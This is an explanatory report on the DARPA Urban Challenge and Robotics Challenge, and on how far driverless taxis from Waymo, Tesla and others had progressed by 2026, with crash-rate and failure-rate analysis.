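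One such decision was the threshold of 3 metres per second. As a car moves, its laser scanner picks up different parts of the objects around it, so a stationary object can appear to move. Talos's software once registered an approaching car when the laser had only hit a patch of wall visible through a gap. A lower threshold might have caught Skynet's movement, but it would have caused more false alarms of this kind. Cornell's team instead estimated statistically which sensor readings belonged to which obstacle. A wrong estimate could produce a phantom obstacle, as happened just before the collision. Both cars were therefore affected by known weaknesses in their teams' methods.

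MIT had adopted its method because of an earlier failure. Its software originally tried to recognise vehicles by their size and position. During one mission, sensor noise caused Talos to lose track of a waiting car and then register it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The team replaced the vehicle category with two broader ones, static and moving obstacles. This removed one source of error but left Talos unable to distinguish a parked car from one that had stopped and might set off again. Human drivers routinely make that distinction. Earlier in the race, for example, a chase-car driver mounted the kerb to avoid driving directly in front of Skynet, although Skynet was paused.

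In deciding how strictly a car should keep to its lane, both teams had also tuned their cars to get into the lane quickly, with situations such as the Area A qualifying test in mind. In that test, the robots had to pull out into heavy two-way traffic between concrete barriers, and a slow merge could have left them facing an oncoming car. The collision happened on a one-way road, where that danger did not exist, but the cars still converged on the same narrow strip. Tuning that suited one DARPA test thus helped cause an accident in another within days.

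### Preparing for the test

DARPA narrowed 89 registered teams to 11 finalists in stages. Each team first had to submit a five-minute video of its vehicle making an emergency stop, following a lane and passing one parked car. Princeton University's team prepared its car for the video in about three months, according to PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, a page by the students who built the car. DARPA then visited 53 teams to watch their vehicles drive, and invited 36 to the qualifying event on the base.

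Many members of the Ford-led team felt that neither the site visits nor the qualifying events had adequately represented the finals, in 2007 or in the earlier races. McBride and colleagues also learned from other teams that "a significant number had designed specifically for the site visit". These teams often used vehicles, sensors or software that they knew they would replace if DARPA invited them to the next round. In such cases, DARPA learned how well a team could build a demonstration, but little about the machine that would race.

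This evidence is second-hand and comes from a team that DARPA removed from the final. McBride and colleagues do not say how many teams did this, but their own entry, a Ford pickup called XAV-250, shows how a system could pass the visit without being fit for the race. The truck met all the requirements, yet within weeks the team concluded that it could not finish its software in time. The team switched to MIT's software and rebuilt much of the truck's computing system, so DARPA received a different system from the one it had approved.

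A change the team made for the qualifying event later put the truck out of the race. In Area C, a test with a blocked road, the truck left the street when it should have turned back and taken another route. While the team looked for a solution, it increased the timer for relaxing the truck's rule against crossing kerbs from about 90 seconds to roughly ten times that, then forgot to change it back. During the final, the truck mistook a gutter or the raised centre of a road for a kerb and stopped at a junction. DARPA disqualified it for the delay. When its crew came to collect it, the truck had a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out.

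The qualifying event did have some predictive value, however. McBride and colleagues thought that one part of it, Area B, closely resembled the final, except that Area B had many stalled cars. Their truck did worst there, failing to complete either run, and on the second run it made the same kind of mistake about a kerb at a junction. Boss, the first vehicle to qualify, won the final.

### How far the robots drove between failures

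McBride and colleagues also used the results to estimate how often the robots failed. If every vehicle fails at the same constant rate α, the exponential formula gives the share P that should complete a course of x miles. Solving it for the rate gives

α = −ln(P)/x

In 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished 132 miles, which implies one failure every 86 miles. In 2007, six of 11 finished what the Ford-led team took to be 60 miles, which implies one every 99 miles. The team also had the impression, from its own long test runs, that significant failures came about 100 miles apart.

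This close agreement is partly an artifact of how finishes are counted. McBride and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation includes the three vehicles that needed human help. If only unassisted finishes count, the rate for 2007 more than doubles.

| Vehicles counted as finishing in 2007 | Rate if the course was 60 miles | Rate if it was 52 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.010 per mile (one per 99 miles) | 0.012 per mile (one per 86 miles) |
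| The three without human help | 0.022 per mile (one per 46 miles) | 0.025 per mile (one per 40 miles) |

On the stricter count, the robots of 2007 failed about twice as often per mile as those of 2005, which is plausible because driving in traffic is harder. But with only 11 robots, six of which finished, the 95% confidence interval for the 2007 failure rate runs from about 0.003 to 0.024 per mile. Chance could therefore have produced a large difference between the two years or hidden one.

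The assumption that all teams share one failure rate does not fit the results of either race. In 2005, at a common rate of 0.012 per mile, about six of the 23 vehicles would have stopped within 26 miles. At least 12 did, which would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate. In 2007, according to Oren, DARPA removed all five of the unsuccessful robots during the first of the three missions. If the missions were about equally long and the robots shared a constant failure rate, all five removals would fall in the first mission only about 1% of the time. Even if the first mission made up half the course, this would happen only about 6% of the time.

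One explanation is that the weak robots failed early and the strong ones carried on. If so, the average rate describes neither Boss nor the robots that dropped out. The course may also have become safer for every robot once there were fewer of them on it, since Oren saw far fewer troublesome encounters in the second mission. If so, a robot's failure rate depended partly on the other robots around it, and the same car might do better or worse among different ones.

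McBride and colleagues then compared the robots with American drivers, who in 2005 averaged about 1.1 million miles per injury and 69 million miles per death. Using a figure of 100 miles between robot failures, the team estimated that people were about four orders of magnitude better at preventing minor accidents and perhaps six orders better at avoiding fatal ones. They called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation and did not claim it was scientifically accurate.

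The comparison wrongly treats a failure that ended a robot's race as the equivalent of a fatal crash. Two of the five robots that DARPA removed had been too slow and were blocking traffic. A human driver who holds up a junction does not appear in the injury statistics, so counting these removals makes the robots look worse. The comparison also makes them look better in other ways, because they drove slowly on streets without pedestrians and officials stopped some of them before they could hit anything.

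These objections may not change the conclusion, though, because the gap is so wide. If Boss had been ten times as reliable as the average in the Ford-led team's calculation, failing only once every 1,000 miles, it would still have failed about a thousand times as often as human drivers injured someone. A single race could hardly have shown that tenfold advantage, because a car that fails once every 100 miles on average still has a 55% chance of completing a 60-mile course. McBride and colleagues concluded that the data refuted predictions of mass-produced driverless cars by 2015. They expected slow, steady improvement in driver-assistance features instead.

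## From the Urban Challenge to driverless taxis

The Ford-led team was unusual in expecting driverless cars to take a long time. Between 2007 and 2017, several contest veterans and carmakers predicted much earlier dates, all of which have passed.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The earliest of these forecasts came true. In February 2007, *Unmanned Cars Ready To Navigate Traffic Within A Few Years?* (Steins, 2007) summarised a CNN story in which Stanford's racing team said it would have a car ready for urban traffic in less than a year. The team meant the mock city of the Urban Challenge, where its car Junior came second that November. Readiness for traffic in general took longer than the "few years" in the headline, and the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020.

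| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Stanford's team: a car ready for urban traffic in under a year | Right, for DARPA's mock city |
| 2008 | Ford-led contest team: no mass-produced driverless cars by 2015 | Right |
| 2013 | Nissan: several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Wrong |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson of Google: his 11-year-old son should not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Wrong; public driverless rides began a year after that, in part of one metropolitan area |
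| 2016 | Ford: driverless taxis in high volume by 2021 | Wrong; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Wrong |
| 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Wrong; its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |

These forecasts don't show how often forecasters are wrong, because they are prominent examples rather than a random sample, and people tend to remember the bold failures. Of the two that held up, one concerned a specific event a few months away, and the other relied on measured failure rates.

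The Ford-led team also cautioned that even a reliable self-driving system would spread slowly. McBride and colleagues pointed out that carmakers did not offer seat belts, even as an option, until 70 years after their invention, and that most Americans did not wear them until laws required it. They also noted that only 4% of American customers were choosing adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

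That argument was sound for cars that people buy, but it does not apply to taxis, because a passenger can try one for the price of a ride and the operator pays for the sensors. McBride and colleagues acknowledged that autonomous vehicles might soon do well in narrow uses, but their examples were mining and highway convoys. They were right about the date but did not foresee that the technology would first reach the public as taxis.

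By 2016, Ford was less cautious and promised a car without a steering wheel within five years. By then, it had more to go on than the results of a race. *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Urmson, 2015) reported that Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles autonomously on public roads. But people sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, so those miles did not show what the cars would do alone.

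Urmson, a veteran of all three DARPA races, also wrote that self-driving vehicles would become commonplace "in the coming years". He gave no date, so the prediction could not be proved wrong. He recalled a better forecast from 2002, before the first race, when the National Research Council judged that the military could not meet Congress's goal for unmanned ground vehicles by 2015.

### From Google's project to public rides

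Google started its self-driving project in 2009, with several contest veterans on the team. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, thirteen years after the Urban Challenge.

Waymo's driverless cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five metropolitan areas through June 2026. By then it was covering more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026).

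In September 2026, Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities by one count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*) counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. By mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo (2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later, the company announced almost 250 square miles of new territory in five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

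The best recent figures for rides come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September 2026, up 50% on a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger. Total driverless miles are therefore only a rough guide to how much people use a system.

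Waymo's rivals are much smaller. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Motional, backed by Hyundai, removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas taxis at the start of December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story listed by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI in *Self-driving & robotaxis*. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla announced its first million miles without a safety monitor in the car on 3 September 2026. Waymo, at 4 million miles a week, covers that distance in less than two days.

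Edwin Olson worked on MIT's car in 2007 and now runs the self-driving company May Mobility. He told Tech Brew, in *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What's next for AV tech?*, that the 2007 car's autonomy "was really bad. But we got there." He said that public sentiment had once been well ahead of the technology but had since fallen behind it.

### Service areas, maps and remote help

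Waymo built a car to drive only on particular streets and in particular conditions, then gradually extended both. Engineers call this level 4 automation, which means the car needs no human driver, but only within specified operating conditions.

A service area is like a contest course in that the operator chooses the area where the car will drive. But it is a far harder test, because the operator can't arrange the traffic, the pedestrians or the destinations. The operator can also collect evidence in the city where it plans to carry passengers, which was not possible in the desert races.

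Detailed maps make the service area easier to drive. Urmson traces their value to the Urban Challenge, where maps helped vehicles anticipate the paths of other cars, look in the right direction at junctions and make better use of limited computing power. Google later developed such maps for entire cities. With the lanes and junctions already mapped, a car can devote more of its processing to moving objects. But the map can become outdated when a road changes.

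In ambiguous situations, a Waymo car can request advice or permission from a remote worker. This remote assistance differs from teleoperation because the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. It lets a company put cars on the road before the software can handle every unusual situation, as long as the car can detect when it needs help and wait safely for an answer.

Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day. That is one every 206 miles. At a constant rate, a car would complete 60 miles, the nominal length of the Urban Challenge, without a stop for help about 75% of the time:

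e^(−60/206) ≈ 0.75

The Ford-led team put the average distance between failures in 2007 at about 100 miles. On the narrow measure of how far a car goes before a person gets involved, performance appears to have only doubled in nineteen years. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars drive in much harder conditions, and a short stop for human guidance is far milder than a failure that ends a race. But it shows why anyone measuring the reliability of a driverless taxi must first decide what counts as a failure.

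| Event counted as a failure | Data | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote assistance | California, July–September 2026 | 206 miles |
| Any collision, however minor | California, July–September 2026 | About 166,000 miles |
| Crash with any reported injury | Five areas, through June 2026 | About 1.5 million miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | Five areas, through June 2026 | About 90 million miles |

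The last figure rests on only about three crashes, so the true distance could easily be half or double that.

Remote help also costs money. Waymo's number of stops per mile did not change between the second and third quarters of 2026, so its need for remote staff is growing with its mileage. Outsiders have trouble comparing companies' use of remote help. Teoh and colleagues found that the federal crash data puts remote staff who steer a car in the same category as those who advise it.

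### Failures that the contests did and did not foreshadow

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported the following year that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

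Once the software did recognise the danger, it delayed braking for a second, because Uber had programmed it to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and faulted Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

No DARPA race had tested these conditions. The Urban Challenge took place in daylight without pedestrians, and nobody sat in the robots, so no contest tested how well a bored person supervises a car that almost always drives correctly. But the 2007 race had exposed a similar software weakness. MIT's car Talos had also mistaken a waiting vehicle for a new arrival, and its safeguard against false alarms had helped cause its collision with Cornell's car. Readers of the study of that collision had reason to ask how Uber's software would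 handle an object it could not classify.

Cruise's accident on 2 October 2023 involved an even rarer sequence of events. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the road.

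The contests had not tested what a car should do after hitting a person. If anything, they favoured cars that kept moving, since DARPA removed vehicles that sat still and blocked traffic. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. Teoh and colleagues say the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes.

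American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. The Urban Challenge required vehicles to pass stopped cars but included no stopped vehicle that they were forbidden to pass, so a car could do well there by treating every stationary vehicle as an obstacle to drive around.

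The San Francisco power cut later that month also exposed problems that a contest was unlikely to reveal. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars had to compete for human attention. The Urban Challenge had no traffic lights, and every robot had its own chase car, so none had to compete for attention.

In 2026 the serious events included more injuries to pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues note that the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In August a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and, according to the police, caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) does not suggest that the Waymo caused the first impact. The sequence resembles the start of the Cruise accident, which suggests that such events are rare for any one car but likely to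 recur in a large fleet.

Other problems in 2026 came from changes to the road. By July, Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. According to a June headline in Carscoops, the publisher of *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), the software "can't spot a closed freeway".

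DARPA never tested vehicles in floods, and its only race in traffic had a top speed of 30 miles per hour. But the 2007 qualifying event did include a blocked road, where the Ford-led team's truck failed to turn back. Autonomous vehicles still had the same kind of problem nineteen years later, at much higher speeds. A contest can show that a condition is difficult, but success in the contest does not mean that engineers have solved the problem everywhere.

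### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers

These accidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. The newest published comparison of accident rates is Waymo's own, which covers the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars drove through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
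| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its human baseline comes from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weighted the baseline towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised it for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these are not reported to the police.

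Without that last adjustment, the human rate for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

The choice of baseline matters when comparing cities. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Most of the difference between the two percentages therefore comes from the human drivers.

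The reduction in injury crashes also varies widely by crash type. Careful driving does more to keep a car from hitting others than from being hit. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 predicted from the baseline. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, supports the same conclusion with older data. Teoh and colleagues examined federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, by which time Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a parking gate touching a car, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The three researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether "a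 reasonable person" would have called the police. They found a call at least possible in 22% of cases.

By that standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in driverless operation, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers, the baseline for comparison, had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

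The judgements were subjective, but small errors would not overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss almost 140 real crashes to erase the difference.

Carscoops highlighted Austin in its headline because Waymo's crash rate there was 4% higher than that of human drivers. That result means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, enough for about two crashes at the study's overall human rate. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles there and, by its own comparison, had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline.

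The two studies are not fully independent. The IIHS researchers made their own judgements about crashes and built their own baseline, but they relied on mileage figures that Waymo published and crash reports that the companies filed. They couldn't study any other operator's crash rate because no other operator had released enough mileage data.

Critics have also questioned how far the results apply, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars are confined to mapped urban roads. Waymo's comparison covers five areas, although the company now operates in many more, and its baseline leaves out freeways, which its cars have begun to use. The baseline is also an average that includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

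Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, thinks it is fair to say that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. But Carscoops quoted him as saying that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His team considers its method unsustainable because someone has to read every report.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries, but the evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. The federal reports in the IIHS study included no fatal crash, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death are compatible with a rate as high as six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's total through June 2026 is close to the 275 million miles that their calculation required, but that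 calculation assumed no deaths and unchanging software. Waymo's published comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries.

### Tesla's video and Tesla's taxis

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving from a house to the company's headquarters in California. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Tesla announced at the same time that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

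The public learned much more about the video from a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified under oath in 2022 that the car had followed a predetermined route using a three-dimensional map. He said that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking itself with nobody inside. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023.

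Elluswamy also said that the video was meant to show what Tesla might build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016. Viewers had no way of knowing this. The video gave no sign of the map, the failed attempts or the number of takes, so viewers could not use it to estimate reliability even roughly.

The 2005 desert race also gave its cars a prepared route, but spectators could count how many vehicles dropped out. Tesla, by contrast, controlled both the course and the record of the runs.

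Tesla's robotaxis first carried paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car to monitor it. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without such monitors. The video therefore came almost ten years before a service that matched its caption, and that service still covered only selected areas.

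In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxi fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable". Even if it meant that nobody was hurt, it would not show that the cars were safer than human drivers. By Waymo's baseline for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so they would cover 380,000 miles without an injury crash about 29% of the time.

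Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to its Austin service that September. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in the following two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board. Without the Cybercabs' mileage, these counts cannot be converted into a crash rate and compared with Waymo's.

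Tesla's taxis also depend on remote staff, and more directly than Waymo's. Musk told shareholders that Cybercabs get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely, according to a CNBC story listed by AIAIAI.FYI. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, writes in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that recent federal crash reports mention remote operators intervening five times.

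A taxi service can reasonably use teleoperation to rescue a stuck car, and doing so does not make the rest of the journey less autonomous. But a total of "unsupervised" miles does not show how often cars needed rescuing, just as the 2016 video did not show that drivers had taken over during practice runs.

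## The Robotics Challenge of 2015 and humanoid robots since

In the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, remote operators guided the robots through nearly every task, though spectators could hardly tell. Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, advise a car that still controls itself.

The contest was a response to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Crews sent robots into the damaged plant, and Romay (2016) cites their experience as evidence that handling objects remotely in such a place is hard. Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015) describes the 32-month programme that followed, in which DARPA recruited and partly funded teams to build robots for emergencies too dangerous for people.

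### Eight tasks in one hour

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. A robot had to drive a small utility vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a plasterboard wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point. The surprise task involved a large switch on the first day and a power plug on the second. Each team had one run a day, with a limit of one hour. A person could do the whole course in under five minutes, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation from the laboratory that came second.

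Conditions had been much easier at the trials eighteen months earlier. The table is based on Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) and an eyewitness account, *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge* (2015).

| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes for each task | 60 minutes for all eight |
| Power | Cable | Battery |
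| Falls | A tether caught the robot | No tether; a reset cost ten minutes |
| Link to operators | Constant | Degraded for much of the course |
| Teams that scored | 13 of 16 | 19 of 23 |
| Teams with more than half the points | 3 | 10 |

The degraded link began once a robot had opened the door and gone inside. Its operators then had a constant connection of only 9,600 bits per second, plus one-second bursts of fast data that could be 30 seconds apart. DARPA hoped this would encourage autonomy, since a robot that did not have to wait for a person would finish sooner.

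DARPA also made some things easier. It cut the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before the finals, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018), the fourth-placed team's account. The debris was so light that heavy wheeled robots pushed through it, and the winners complained that they had prepared for something harder. The rise from three to ten teams with more than half the points therefore reflects both better robots and an easier course, but how much each contributed is unknown.

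The 2013 trials predicted the 2015 ranking quite well, with one large exception. The teams that came second, third and fifth in the trials took the same places in the finals. But KAIST, the South Korean university team that won the finals, had scored only 8 points in the trials, against 27 for the leader, Schaft (Vision Systems Design, *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*). The top eight teams were due to advance, and KAIST was not among them. DARPA (2014) added KAIST and two other teams with 8 points to the finalists only after Google bought Schaft and Schaft moved to the self-funded part of the programme.

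### Three complete runs, none repeated

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST won $2 million with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds, about nine times as long as Calvert thinks a person would need. IHMC, a research institute in Florida, came second, and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue came third. Schwarz and colleagues used video to estimate how the time was spent.

| Task | KAIST | IHMC | Tartan Rescue |
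|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0:50 | 1:30 | 1:57 |
| Get out of the vehicle | 4:13 | 4:53 | 13:56 |
| Door | 1:10 | 2:22 | 8:44 |
| Valve | 0:42 | 3:17 | 0:55 |
| Cut the wall | 10:12 | 10:24 | 13:33 |
| Rubble | 1:11 | 4:00 | 1:51 |
| Surprise task | 7:15 (plug) | 5:42 (plug) | 1:12 (switch) |
| Stairs | 4:35 | 4:48 | 4:58 |
| Moving between tasks | 14:16 | 13:13 | 8:11 |

Each of the three best teams completed the course in only one of its two runs. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, was the only one to score eight points on the first day, but it could not repeat the result on the second, when KAIST and IHMC overtook it. No other team completed the course, so the whole field had three complete runs out of at most 46.

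The final standings counted only each team's better run, which hid this inconsistency and gave little credit for steady performance. WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, entered an Atlas, a two-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. *No Falls, No Resets*, the team's own paper by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that the team scored 14 of 16 points over the two days and was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. The robot moved slowly on purpose, taking four seconds per step. Its software froze it when an unexpected force threatened to push it over, which twice prevented a fall.

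NimbRo Rescue, from the University of Bonn, placed higher than a slower robot because it scored seven points in 34 minutes on one of its two runs. On the other run, an operator's mistake ended the robot's exit from the vehicle, and the robot later got stuck in the debris until several of its motors overheated. Someone choosing a robot to send into a reactor building might well have preferred the slower one.

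### The people in the garage

The operators worked in a garage on the other side of the fairground. Schwarz and colleagues explain in unusual detail what NimbRo's did there.

One operator drove with a gaming steering wheel and pedal. The robot's hand copied the movement of the wheel, and its leg pressed the accelerator. Another operator wore a virtual-reality headset for the switch and the drill, and moved the robot's arms with hand-held controllers. The valve needed less direct control. An operator marked its position in a three-dimensional image, then started a prepared series of movements. The team listened through a microphone in the robot's hand to check that the drill was running. When the automatic cut missed part of the circle, an operator moved the arm upwards and broke out the rest of the plasterboard.

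Other teams left more to the robot. Knight (2015) reports in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and let their Atlas robot plan how to reach it. Nine people controlled NimbRo's robot at different stages.

IHMC's run, which placed second, was closer to NimbRo's. Calvert describes it as "scrupulous direct teleoperation", with operators stepping through scripted actions one at a time. Yet members of WPI-CMU who studied the finals concluded that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different levels of control. An Atlas kept its own balance and calculated its joint movements, while people found the objects, chose the actions and checked the results.

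Spectators could not tell whether a robot was carrying out a person's command or its own plan. During the long pauses, a robot standing motionless in front of a valve might have been computing a movement, or its operators might have been waiting for the next burst of data. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Knight that the robots were "mostly just puppets".

Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, placed observers in the control rooms of 20 of the 23 teams and also watched every robot on the field. Teams did better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors. KAIST's researchers gave a similar explanation for their win.

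DARPA did not hide the operators' role, and remote control is acceptable for a disaster robot. But a completed task was evidence of what a robot could do with a crew that had practised for months. It was much weaker evidence of what the robot would do if the crew made a mistake or lost the connection, both of which happened.

### Why the robots failed

For the WPI-CMU study *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked all the teams what had gone wrong and compared their answers with videos of the event. Reporting was voluntary, and a team may not know the cause of its own failure or want to publish it, so the study is a good guide to the kinds of failure that occurred but not to how often each kind occurred.

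The top six teams all made major operator errors, each leading to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. This result is hard to dismiss because it counts against the teams that reported it. The researchers found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, but hurrying did cause problems for the operators.

Small differences between practice and the event also caused problems. KAIST ran into trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese team's robot fell as it came off the rough terrain because the team's estimate of the ground level was off by four centimetres. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had been stable for a long time, perhaps because it was running its robot on a battery for the first time.

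IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had all built replicas of the course and tested their robots on them, but bugs still caused falls or poor performance. Atkeson and colleagues had seen something similar in Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project on walking robots. Behaviours that worked "perfectly and robustly" in the teams' laboratories failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at a DARPA site. Builders of a replica can copy only the features they know to be important, and nobody had considered that the length of a drill bit might matter.

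Then there was the hardware. The WPI-CMU Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and it was rare for both of its electric forearms to work at the same time. Suppose a robot averages five hours between failures. At a constant rate, its chance of getting through a one-hour run is

e^(−1/5) ≈ 82%

and its chance of getting through an eight-hour shift is

e^(−8/5) ≈ 20%

An hour-long contest would usually make such a robot look dependable, although it would break down on four working days out of five.

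Communications also failed in ways DARPA had not planned. WPI-CMU lost its connection for at least six minutes in a part of the course that was supposed to have full service. CHIMP lost its connection while driving and crashed the vehicle, although programming the robot to stop would have been easy.

Atkeson and colleagues argued that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to rescue it. They thought that, of the teams that tried every task, only CHIMP and their own robot would have survived both days by that standard. They had an obvious interest in that comparison, but they also judged that no entrant, including theirs, could cope with a site like Fukushima Daiichi.

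### Robots falling down

The public mostly saw the robots fall. A compilation of falls by the magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million views in its first month, ten times as many as DARPA's own. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) called the machines "almost universally unimpressive". Crowe (2015), in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, was also underwhelmed, but thought on reflection that expectations had been too high.

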